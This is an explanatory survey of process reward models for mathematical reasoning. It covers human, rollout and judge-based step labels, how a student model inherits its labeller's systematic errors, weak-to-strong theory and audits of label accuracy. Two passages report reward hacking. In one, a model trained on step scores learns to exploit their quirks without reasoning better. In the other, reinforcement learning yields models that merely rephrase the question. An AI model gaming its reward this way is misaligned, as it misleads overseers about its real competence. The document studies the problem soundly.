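# How Reward Models Learn the Mistakes of Automated Step Labels

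## Step labels, the models that make them, and the models that learn from them

A process reward model is an AI model that scores each step of a solution for correctness. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate answers, to guide a search through possible solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. To train a process reward model, developers need many reasoning steps, each with a step label that marks it correct or incorrect. People wrote the early labels by hand. Now another AI model usually writes them and gets some wrong, so the reward model (the student) may learn the mistakes of its labeller (the teacher) along with the mathematics.

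Take a small problem: if 2x + 10 = 4, what is x² + 1? A language model might answer like this.

1. To find x, subtract 10 from both sides.
2. Since 4 − 10 = 6, this gives 2x = 6.
3. Dividing by 2 gives x = 3.
4. Squaring gives x² = 9.
5. So x² + 1 = 10.

The answer is right, but the subtraction in step 2 is wrong. Since 4 − 10 is −6, x should be −3. The solution reaches the right answer only because squaring x removes the sign.

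An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, so its training data would label this solution as good. A good process reward model would score step 1 high and step 2 low. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked solutions in which open-weight models had reached the right answer. They found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH.

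Steps 3 to 5 are harder to mark. Step 3 follows from the line above it, since 6 divided by 2 is 3, but x is not 3. One annotator could reasonably call the step correct and another incorrect. Labelling therefore usually stops at the first error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) adds the practical reason that a person checking a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway, so marking the place takes little extra work. Some teams discard the remaining steps, and others mark them all incorrect because the reasoning so far is no longer sound.

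### Human labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind collected an early set of human step labels for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. After cleaning, the team had 1,560 labelled solutions and 9,856 step labels.

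OpenAI's PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released, is about eighty times larger. Labellers marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for doubtful cases, such as a technically valid step that was a poor idea. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to push them towards one way of solving the problem. Each labeller first had to mark 30 control questions and match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. The full dataset has 1,085,590 labels. Excluding control questions and unfinished tasks leaves about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

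Human labelling was expensive. Lightman and colleagues, who collected the best-known human labels, could not afford to repeat the collection under different conditions, so for their smaller experiments they used their largest reward model to label the training data. Harder problems are even more expensive to label. When Zheng and colleagues hired experts, even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated over olympiad problems, so the team gave them reference solutions. Each solution needed three matching verdicts from at most five people, and about 30% of the solutions never got them.

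### Rollout labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere, labels steps automatically to avoid the cost of human annotation. It redefines a good step as one that can still lead to the correct answer. A computer can test that, provided somebody already knows the answer.

The procedure begins with a problem, its known answer, and a model-written solution. For each step, the researchers give a language model (the completer) the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and have it finish the solution several times. The step's label depends on how many of these completions reach the known answer. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and labelled roughly 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. They also labelled 160 steps by hand and found that 86% of the automatic labels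 were correct in their best setting.

There are two ways to turn the completions into a label. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion reached the right answer and 0 if none did. A soft label is the share that reached it, so three successes in eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried higher thresholds for a hard label of 1, and the reward model got worse at locating errors with each appreciable increase. The evidence conflicts on whether hard or soft labels are better. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, report 70.1% accuracy on individual steps after training on soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found no difference on unfiltered labels, but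 suspected that noise was hiding one.

In the faulty subtraction above, the completer receives "2x = 6" and works out that x is 3, its square is 9, and the answer is 10. If it does this all eight times, the wrong step gets a perfect label, hard or soft. The completer has made no error, and the label correctly reflects what the procedure measures, which is whether the solution is likely to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that rollout labels train something closer to a value model, which predicts future success, than to a checker of the current step. Conversely, a correct step on a problem too hard for the completer can lead to eight failures and a label of 0.

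Running eight completions from every step is slow, so Luo and colleagues at Google built OmegaPRM to reduce the work. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs completions from the middle. If any succeed, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half for the error; otherwise it searches the first half. It keeps halving the section it searches until it finds the first error. In their example, a quarter of the completions from step 4 succeed, half of those from step 6, and none from step 7, so step 7 is the first error. A solution in sixteen pieces takes four checks, compared with sixteen by the brute-force method. OmegaPRM also keeps the completions and searches some of them for errors, favouring wrong ones that started from a point where the completer usually succeeds. With the same amount of computation, the brute-force method produced 200,000 labelled examples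 and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which the team used 1.5 million for training.

The search relies on every check being correct. If the completer repairs an early mistake and reaches the right answer, the algorithm moves to the wrong half of the solution, and later checks cannot return it to the right half. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels include both false positives and false negatives, and that the effect on the reward model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues had written much the same about Math-Shepherd.

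### Judge labels

A more direct method is to ask a language model whether each step is correct. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, did this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 860,000 samples. They gave the model the problem and the solution, divided into numbered paragraphs. They told it to go through the paragraphs in order, recalculate where that helps, and stop at the first one with an error and explain what went wrong. A judge that recalculates 4 − 10 will catch the faulty subtraction that the completer continued past.

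The judge's prompt doesn't include a known answer, so judge labels can be used where rollout labels are awkward or impossible to produce. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies them to systems that look up documents before answering, where a step may be a search query and the judge has to decide whether the query was sensible. Its judge was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, whose labels agreed with the researchers' own on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 runs. The weakness of this method is that a judge that is wrong about some piece of mathematics will accept the same bad step wherever it appears.

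*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a line of research in which formal verification tools, rather than people or a language model, supply the supervision for step-level checkers. These tools are programs that check statements against fixed logical rules, so using them removes the language model judge's blind spots wherever researchers can put the reasoning into a form the tools accept.

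### How researchers measure a process reward model

Two tests recur throughout the literature, and they can disagree.

ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from their expert annotations, has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. The model under test must identify the first wrong step or classify the whole solution as correct. A process reward model only produces scores, so researchers set a threshold to turn them into an answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error.

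The result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the first error in flawed solutions and how often it passes flawless ones. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a model can't score well by approving everything. One reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's labels came close to approving everything on Omni-MATH. It passed 95.0% of the flawless solutions and found the first error in 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score is 7.7, while the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 49.5.

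Best-of-N tests how useful a reward model is for choosing among solutions. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the researchers check the final answer of the solution with the highest score. If the reward model scores each step, the researchers combine the step scores into one number per solution, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. With 1,860 solutions per problem, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of a set of competition problems right using their process reward model, compared with 72.4% using an outcome reward model and 69.6% taking the most common answer.

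However, best-of-N checks only final answers, so the worked solution above would count as a success. A reward model that penalized the bad subtraction and ranked another solution first could not raise its score by doing so, and would lower it if that solution's answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked one Qwen model's right answers by hand and found flawed reasoning behind 5.1% of them on grade-school problems and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A good best-of-N result on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can tell a correct step from an incorrect one.

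### Three separate claims

Some wrong labels are random and teach the student nothing false. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer half the time from some correct step. On average, all eight completions will fail in one of every 256 such cases, and the step will get a hard label of 0. Nothing in the step's text distinguishes it from the other 255, so the student has no pattern to learn, and a fresh set of completions would almost certainly correct the label.

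The sign slip before squaring is different, because fresh completions will produce the same wrong label, and so will other problems with the same structure. This error is systematic, meaning that it recurs on a kind of step that a student can learn to recognise. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with ProcessBench's expert annotations and found broader patterns. The rollout labels tended to place the first error too early on problems the completer could seldom solve, and too late when the completer could repair the mistake and carry on. Random error can also be partly systematic. If the completer succeeds only one time in five, all eight completions fail about 17% of the time. Each failure is still due to chance, but such failures are more common on hard problems, and a student can detect difficulty.

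The worry about automated labels combines three claims: the labels contain systematic errors, the reward model makes the same kinds of errors on new steps, and these errors harm whatever relies on the reward model. Each claim can be true without the next, and most studies address only one or two of them.

An audit like the one by Ding and colleagues can show whether label errors follow patterns by comparing the labels with careful human marks. It doesn't require training a reward model, so it cannot show on its own what a reward model would learn from the labels.

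It is harder to show that the student reproduces its teacher's mistakes. The student might avoid them because it is better at mathematics than its teacher, or because correct labels on similar steps outweigh the wrong ones. A poor ProcessBench score is not enough evidence, since a reward model can be bad at finding errors for reasons unrelated to its teacher's mistakes. Researchers have to show that the student's mistakes match the teacher's, and the cleanest way is to put a known error in the labels and check whether the trained student repeats it.

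Unreliable step scores may do harm when they are used in training or search. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit regular quirks in them, so that its reward rises while its reasoning gets no better. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) used step scores to decide which partial solutions to extend, and found no statistically significant gain over best-of-N, despite using more compute. They attribute this to the search relying more heavily on unreliable scores. Their result is some evidence that bad scores do harm in use, but it doesn't establish why the scores were bad. The cause could be flawed labels or problems unlike anything in the training data.

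## What theory says about learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

To train a process reward model, developers adjust it until its scores predict the labels, and they usually measure the fit with a loss called cross-entropy. For a step with label y and score r, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write it as

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

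which is small when r is close to y. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the step is really correct.

Suppose the training data contain many steps that the student cannot tell apart, and the teacher marks a share q of them correct. If the student gives each of these steps the score r, its average loss on them is −[q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)], and setting the derivative to zero gives r = q. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) relies on an identity that gives the same result. Cross-entropy equals the labels' own entropy, which the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between labels and scores, which is zero only when the two match. With enough data, and enough capacity to treat each kind of step separately, the student's score therefore tends to the probability that the teacher would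 mark the step correct. Squared error, which Zhang and colleagues used for soft labels, is also minimized at r = q.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) similarly shows that a strong student's performance converges to its weak teacher's if the student overfits the teacher's labels and the data are unlimited.

### Two teachers that are right 80% of the time

If a teacher flips each true label at random with probability 0.2, it marks correct steps correct 80% of the time and incorrect steps correct 20% of the time, so the student's scores for them tend to 0.8 and 0.2. A cut-off at 0.5 then sorts every step correctly, even though a fifth of the training labels were wrong. The same holds for any flip rate below one half. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this property immunity.

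Immunity to random errors applies to yes-or-no decisions but not to scores, and developers often multiply step scores to rank whole solutions. Suppose each correct step scores 0.8 and each wrong step scores 0.2. A flawless twelve-step solution would get 0.8 to the twelfth power, about 0.07. A five-step solution with one wrong step would get 0.8 to the fourth power times 0.2, about 0.08, and would rank higher. Even purely random errors can therefore make best-of-N selection somewhat worse.

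Now suppose a teacher is right on 80% of steps and always wrong on the rest, which are all of one kind. For example, it might accept every sign error that a later squaring hides. With more labels, the student's score tends to 1 on these errors and to the right value on all other steps. The student is then also 80% accurate, and it is wrong on exactly the steps its teacher gets wrong. More labels from the same teacher make the student more confident without correcting these errors.

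A teacher that is inconsistent about the slips falls between these two cases. If it accepts 60% of them, the student's score tends to 0.6, which is above the cut-off, so the student accepts all of them and does worse on slips than its teacher. If the teacher accepts 40%, the student rejects them all. A student with enough data and capacity mislabels any kind of step that it can recognise and that its teacher mislabels more than half the time.

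Zhu and colleagues turn this into a theorem using a quantity called relative signal strength. With two possible labels, it is the distance of the teacher's probability of "correct" from one half, divided by the distance of the true probability from one half. It is zero if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. The random teacher has a signal strength of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 on every step. The teacher with the blind spot has a strength of 1 on most steps and 0 on the slips. For any learning method that sees only the teacher's labels, the worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by at least half the share of low-signal steps, which is 10% here. The bound is half the share because a learner that knew which steps were affected could guess at random on them and be wrong only half the time.

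For ordinary training that ignores the label errors, the guaranteed upper limit is the full 20% plus a term that shrinks with more data. This guarantee assumes that the functions the student can learn are limited in complexity and include the one that always picks the teacher's most likely label. A cleverer training method therefore has little room to improve on ordinary training unless it uses information beyond the labels.

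A language model that labels steps is closer to the teacher with the blind spot. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out that when one model is trained on another's labels, the teacher is a fixed function of its input, right on some inputs and wrong on others. Its errors are not random, so the standard results on random noise do not apply. This describes a judge's labels well if the judge always gives its most likely verdict. Rollout labels do involve chance, but the chance of a wrong label depends on the step.

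### What rollout labels converge to

Let p be the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from a given step. All K continuations fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The table shows how this probability grows with the number of continuations.

| Completer's chance of success, p | K = 8 | K = 32 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
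| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If the completer repairs a wrong step one time in five, the step is labeled correct 83% of the time with eight continuations and 99.9% of the time with 32, so the extra computation makes the label worse. More continuations help when a step is correct but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds from it only one time in twenty. That step is labeled incorrect 66% of the time with eight continuations and 19% of the time with 32. More continuations therefore reduce false negatives but add false positives, and with enough of them, every step from which the completer has any chance of succeeding is labeled correct.

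The formula also gives the rule that a student would learn from hard labels in the limit. With eight continuations and a cut-off of 0.5, the student would accept any step from which the completer succeeds more than 8.3% of the time. With 32 continuations, that threshold falls to 2.1%.

Soft labels avoid this drift because their average is p however many continuations the researchers run. For p = 0.2, the typical sampling error is 0.14 with eight continuations and 0.07 with 32. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a student trained on the observed share as if it were exact may overfit this sampling noise, and suggests accounting for the noise by treating the label as a count, such as two successes in eight trials. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) describes the Monte Carlo estimate as unbiased, which is true when the quantity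 being estimated is the success rate from the current step.

A step's correctness is different from its p. In the two cases above, the wrong step has p = 0.2 and the correct step has p = 0.05, so any threshold on p that accepts the correct step also accepts the wrong one. Even infinitely many continuations, which would measure both values exactly, would leave them in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues similarly object that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not change with the completer. Yet a stronger completer that succeeds from the same correct step 90% of the time would almost always give it a hard label of 1, while the weaker one usually gives it 0.

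Training only on final answers, without the continuations, has the same problem. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a theorem that an optimally trained outcome model, applied to a partial solution, estimates the likelihood of reaching the right answer.

### The case for rewarding the chance of success

Some researchers want exactly that quantity. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) mentions in a footnote that the literature uses "process reward model" for both models that judge whether a step is correct and models that predict success.

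In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give the best-developed argument for predicting success. They argue that search and reinforcement learning are meant to produce correct final answers, and that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find one. They propose rewarding progress, which is the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it. In one of their examples, a search can keep either a step that lowers the chance by 0.05 from a promising position or one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor position. Ranking by the chance alone keeps the first, while counting progress makes the search more likely to keep the second.

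"Rewarding Progress" scores each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. It measures that chance with a separate model, the prover, which serves as the completer. Measuring progress with the model being trained would add nothing in reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithm already computes it from the outcome reward. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, searching with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by over 6% and cut the samples needed by a factor of five to six.

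A step's progress is the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. When progress is summed over a solution, every intermediate chance is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the final outcome, 1 or 0, minus the chance at the start. All solutions to a problem share the same start, so adding exact progress rewards to the outcome reward doesn't change which finished solutions rank highest. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites it in favour of process reward models generally, but the guarantee only covers rewards that are differences between successive values. It doesn't cover a model that gives a raw correctness score as the reward at each step, since a longer solution can then collect more reward.

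*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the progress measured under any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. It also proves that if the data cover the relevant solutions well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

*AgentPRM* (2025) scores the actions of AI agents by their promise and progress towards a goal. For some tasks, it is hard to see what else one would reward. An action such as opening a web page can be useful or useless, but calling it "correct" in the mathematical sense means little.

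The argument holds, then, where only the final result matters and somebody can check it, but even there it depends on the prover. Setlur and colleagues prove their main theorem assuming that the chances of success are known exactly and that the policy can adjust its behaviour separately in every situation. Under those assumptions, the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's chances of success differ clearly between candidate steps, and smaller when the steps that help the prover differ too much from those that help the model in training.

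A prover that is too strong can solve the problem from any point, so no step changes its chance of success. One way to build a stronger prover is to let a model make K attempts and keep the best, which succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K if the best attempt is always identified. This is the same formula as for hard labels, and it saturates in the same way. When Setlur and colleagues searched with the smallest Gemma model, the best prover used four attempts, and provers with two or 32 attempts did worse. For the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one. When they rewarded the raw chance of success under strong provers, reinforcement learning produced models that only rephrased the question.

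The argument fails when someone relies on the steps themselves, for example to check a proof or find the first error. In the solution that turns 4 − 10 into 6 and later squares the result, suppose the completer reaches the right answer every time both before and after the slip. The slip then makes zero progress, as a correct subtraction would, and the flawed solution earns the same total reward as a flawless one. Better estimates would not help, because the rewards are already exact. Setlur and colleagues' experiments measured final answers, so they provide no evidence about uses that rely on the steps.

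*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the chance of success under a particular language model, so scores learned from one completer can mislead a search that uses another. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains on correctness and success separately. Its correctness labels come from the language model DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge, and its success labels come from continuations. That seems the sensible way to settle the dispute, since each label is then used only for what it measures.

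### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student with the blind spot copied its teacher because it could recognise the affected steps and had unlimited data about them. Real students have limited data, and they usually begin as pretrained language models that can already do some mathematics. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger student does better than the weaker teacher that labelled its data. In the best-known demonstration, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 and outperformed it.

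Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain this with geometry. Picture every function the student can compute as a region and the teacher as a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point of the region nearest the teacher. If the true function lies inside the region and the region is convex, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives

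student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the remaining disagreement between student and teacher. If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that reproduces its teacher perfectly has no misfit and no guaranteed gain, which agrees with the cross-entropy limit.

The theorem assumes squared error, a convex set of functions, a student that can represent the truth exactly and enough data to find the best fit. A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms. Convexity holds if developers freeze a pretrained model and train only a final linear layer, but generally fails if they train all the weights. The most important assumption is that the student can represent the truth exactly, because it means that pretraining has already given the student features from which a simple rule can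 determine correctness. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies a setting where the student's earlier training data and the teacher's labels are both biased. In that setting, training on the teacher's labels generally fails to recover the true function, even with unlimited data.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to classification, the usual setting for process reward models. Standard training uses the KL divergence from the teacher's labels to the student's scores, but their proof requires the reverse direction, which generally gives a different value. Their result still requires convexity and a student that can represent the truth, and it assumes that the teacher gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. With hard labels, the reversed divergence is infinite unless the student also outputs exactly 0 or 1. The theorem therefore gives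 no guarantee for a reward model trained in the ordinary way on hard rollout labels.

Lang and colleagues take a different route, which does not require the student's functions to form a convex set. They ask whether the wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, where neighbours might be paraphrases of one another. A student that gives neighbours the same answer cannot copy an isolated mistake without also getting the surrounding examples wrong. If α is the teacher's error rate among examples with the same true label, and the student treats all neighbours alike, the bound is

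student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c).

The number c measures how well the two groups connect. If c is 0.8, any large enough set of correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and those neighbours' share of their group must be more than 0.8 times the set's share of its own. The theorem requires α to be below one half and the student to fit the teacher's labels reasonably well. It adds a penalty for examples on which the student's answer changes between neighbours, and another version allows students whose answers are consistent across most neighbours but not all.

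They tested the idea on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it used "horrible" more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else, so the researchers instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. On negative reviews, where they measured c at about 0.85, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews, where c was about 0.50, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35% in its worst run.

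For step labels, this suggests that a student can correct a judge that rejects a bad inference in most wordings and accepts it in a few. The student is much less likely to correct the label on the slip before squaring, because rewording the slip doesn't stop the completer from reaching the right answer, so its neighbours carry the same wrong label. Neighbourhoods also have to be defined carefully in mathematics. The lines "2x = 6" and "2x = −6" differ by one character, and a student that treats them alike must get one of them wrong.

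*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory by looking for the examples that make correction possible, which are those with both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a hard pattern that only the student can use. For example, a step might contain an obvious arithmetic mistake and also misuse a theorem. The teacher rejects the step for the arithmetic, and the student can learn from that label that misusing the theorem also suggests a step is wrong.

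Limiting the data can also help. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student with the same capacity and training rules, both linear regressions that fit their training data exactly. The student typically outperforms the teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples falls in an intermediate range. With too few examples it learns too little, and with too many it can absorb the teacher's noise. Depending on the noise and the structure of the data, the student can also outperform the teacher at every number of examples below the number of parameters, or in two separate ranges. They note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw harm from too many teacher labels in real language models.

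Other theorems from 2026 describe how large the gain can be in random-feature models, which are simple networks whose first layer is random and fixed. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides the teacher's error into variance, which depends on the particular sample the teacher learned from, and bias, which would remain with a different sample. If variance dominates, there is always some student whose error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's. A student can reduce bias only under further conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in the best case the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. This result assumes that the target function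 is particularly simple and that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. For other targets and stopping times, they find smaller gains or none.

A teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be, as the two teachers that were right 80% of the time showed. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this precise for squared error and students that are linear in their labels. In the main case, the student's error is the error it would have had with true labels plus the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. The student filters out the rest of the teacher's error. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

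The teachers' labels alone can't show whether a student outperforms its teacher. Li and Cai describe two cases with identical inputs, teachers and trained students, which differ only in the unknown true labels. The student outperforms its teacher in one case and does worse than it in the other, so any test that uses no true labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A modest number of true labels can be enough to decide, because they only have to resolve the few differences between the possible truths that would change the decision.

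## How often automated step labels are wrong, and in which direction

Wang and colleagues reported 86% accuracy for Math-Shepherd's rollout labels based on only 160 steps, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 91%. The figure is also the accuracy per step, and one wrong label can put a solution's first error in the wrong place. If each label were right 86% of the time, independently of the others, only 40% of six-step solutions would have every label right.

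Later audits use far more human marks, and they record where the labels go wrong as well as how often.

### Errors flagged too early and too late

Ding and colleagues tested rollout labels on all 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. As completers, they used four open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters each. Two were general models from Meta's Llama family, and two were Qwen models specialised in mathematics. For each completer, they made hard labels from eight continuations per step. They counted the first step labelled 0 as the first error, and treated a solution with no such step as error-free.

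Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the wrong verdict on 56.2% of ProcessBench solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 51.8%. A verdict is wrong if it misses an error, reports one that isn't there, or puts it at the wrong step. Marking every solution error-free would be wrong on 65% of them. Labels in an ordinary training set are probably wrong less often, because ProcessBench is a hard test. About three fifths of its solutions answer olympiad-level problems, whereas Ding and colleagues took their training problems from MATH, an easier set of competition problems.

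The labelled error comes too early when the problem is too hard for the completer. Suppose a solution is correct until step 6, but finishing it from step 3 requires an idea that the completer can't produce. All eight continuations fail, so step 3 is labelled the first error, and steps 3 to 5 are rejected although they are correct. The labelled error comes too late when the completer can repair the mistake. If a solution goes wrong at step 2, the completer may still reach the right answer from steps 2 and 3, and fail only from step 4, after more mistakes have accumulated. Steps 2 and 3 are then false positives, wrongly labelled as correct.

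Ding and colleagues had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch to find out when early and late labels occur. The early labels clustered on problems the completer seldom solved, but the pattern of late labels varied by model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, late labels clustered on problems it usually solved, which the researchers attribute to its skill at correcting errors. With the Llama model, they were spread more evenly.

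Expert mistakes could produce part of the first pattern. If the experts missed an early error in a hard solution, a rollout label that correctly marked it would look premature. But expert mistakes can't explain the difference between the two completers, because both were compared with the same expert marks.

Labels were most accurate on problems that the completer usually solved. If the completer had solved a problem in at least three quarters of its attempts, a solution labeled error-free from the rollouts was much less likely to contain an error. When the rollouts indicated an error on these problems, the labeled location was usually close to the true one, more often after it than before, and large misses were rare. Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer should match the difficulty of the problems.

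*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a mathematical model of rollout labelling to derive how reliability varies among steps with a hard label of 1. Steps from which only a few continuations succeeded are the least reliable, and reliability rises steadily with the number of successes. Reliability here refers to the step's underlying chance of success, so a person wouldn't necessarily call an unreliable step wrong. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they required more successes for a label of 1, probably because many steps with only one or two successes are correct steps in hard problems.

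### Larger completers did not label better

Xie and colleagues tested whether better completers fix wrong rollout labels, as they would if weak completers were the only cause. They compared hard rollout labels with human labels on steps from PRM800K's test set. The completers were seven Qwen2.5 models: four specialised in mathematics, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and three general models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

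The last column of the table gives the F1 score after a language model checked the continuations and discounted every success that depended on explicitly correcting the step being labeled.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | F1 without self-corrected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.729 |
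| 7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| 14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| 32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 0.680 |

This F1 is the ordinary harmonic mean of precision and recall, unlike the one ProcessBench uses. The gains in the last column are arithmetically possible only if it measures how well the labels identify incorrect steps, because discounting successes can change a label from "correct" to "incorrect" but never the reverse. If so, the table's figures imply that between 45% and 59% of the test steps were incorrect. Giving every step the more common label would therefore have scored between 0.5 and 0.6 in accuracy, compared with 0.665 for the best completers.

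Accuracy and F1 together show the direction of the errors. With the smallest mathematics model as completer, the rollouts correctly rejected 40% of all the steps tested and correctly accepted 26%. With the general 7-billion-parameter model, they correctly rejected only 21%, but partly made up for this by correctly accepting 40%. The general model's labels were more lenient on both correct and incorrect steps, and the 32-billion-parameter model's labels were much the same.

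Xie and colleagues blame self-correction by the completer. Their filter, which discounts self-corrected successes, is a test of this explanation. It raised F1 by 0.13 to 0.16 for the general models and by only 0.03 to 0.07 for the mathematics models. The average gap between the two groups shrank from 0.13 to 0.04, so self-correction seems to account for most of it. All seven models come from one family, and the general models differ from the mathematics models in training as well as size, so the result doesn't show that a larger completer always labels worse.

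After filtering, about a third of the labels still disagreed with the human ones. Some of these labels mark correct steps as wrong because the completer failed from them, and the filter cannot correct that. The filter also misses any mistake that the completer never explicitly corrects, such as the sign error that a later squaring hides.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Hand checks of right answers give an idea of how common such mistakes are. Zhang and colleagues checked answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and Zheng and colleagues checked answers from twelve, on the same four problem sets.

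| Problem set | Flawed right answers, one Qwen model | Flawed right answers, twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 43.4% | 51.8% |

Each of these solutions contains a wrong step from which a model still reached the right answer. A completer of similar ability has a fair chance of doing the same at least once in eight tries. Ding and colleagues list such solutions among the errors that rollouts cannot handle.

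Zheng and colleagues found that the rate of these false positives rose with problem difficulty for every model, and that no model's rate was notably worse than the others'. A student that can recognise a hard problem could therefore partly predict them.

On hard problems, then, rollout labels err in both directions, with many false negatives and many false positives.

### Language models as judges

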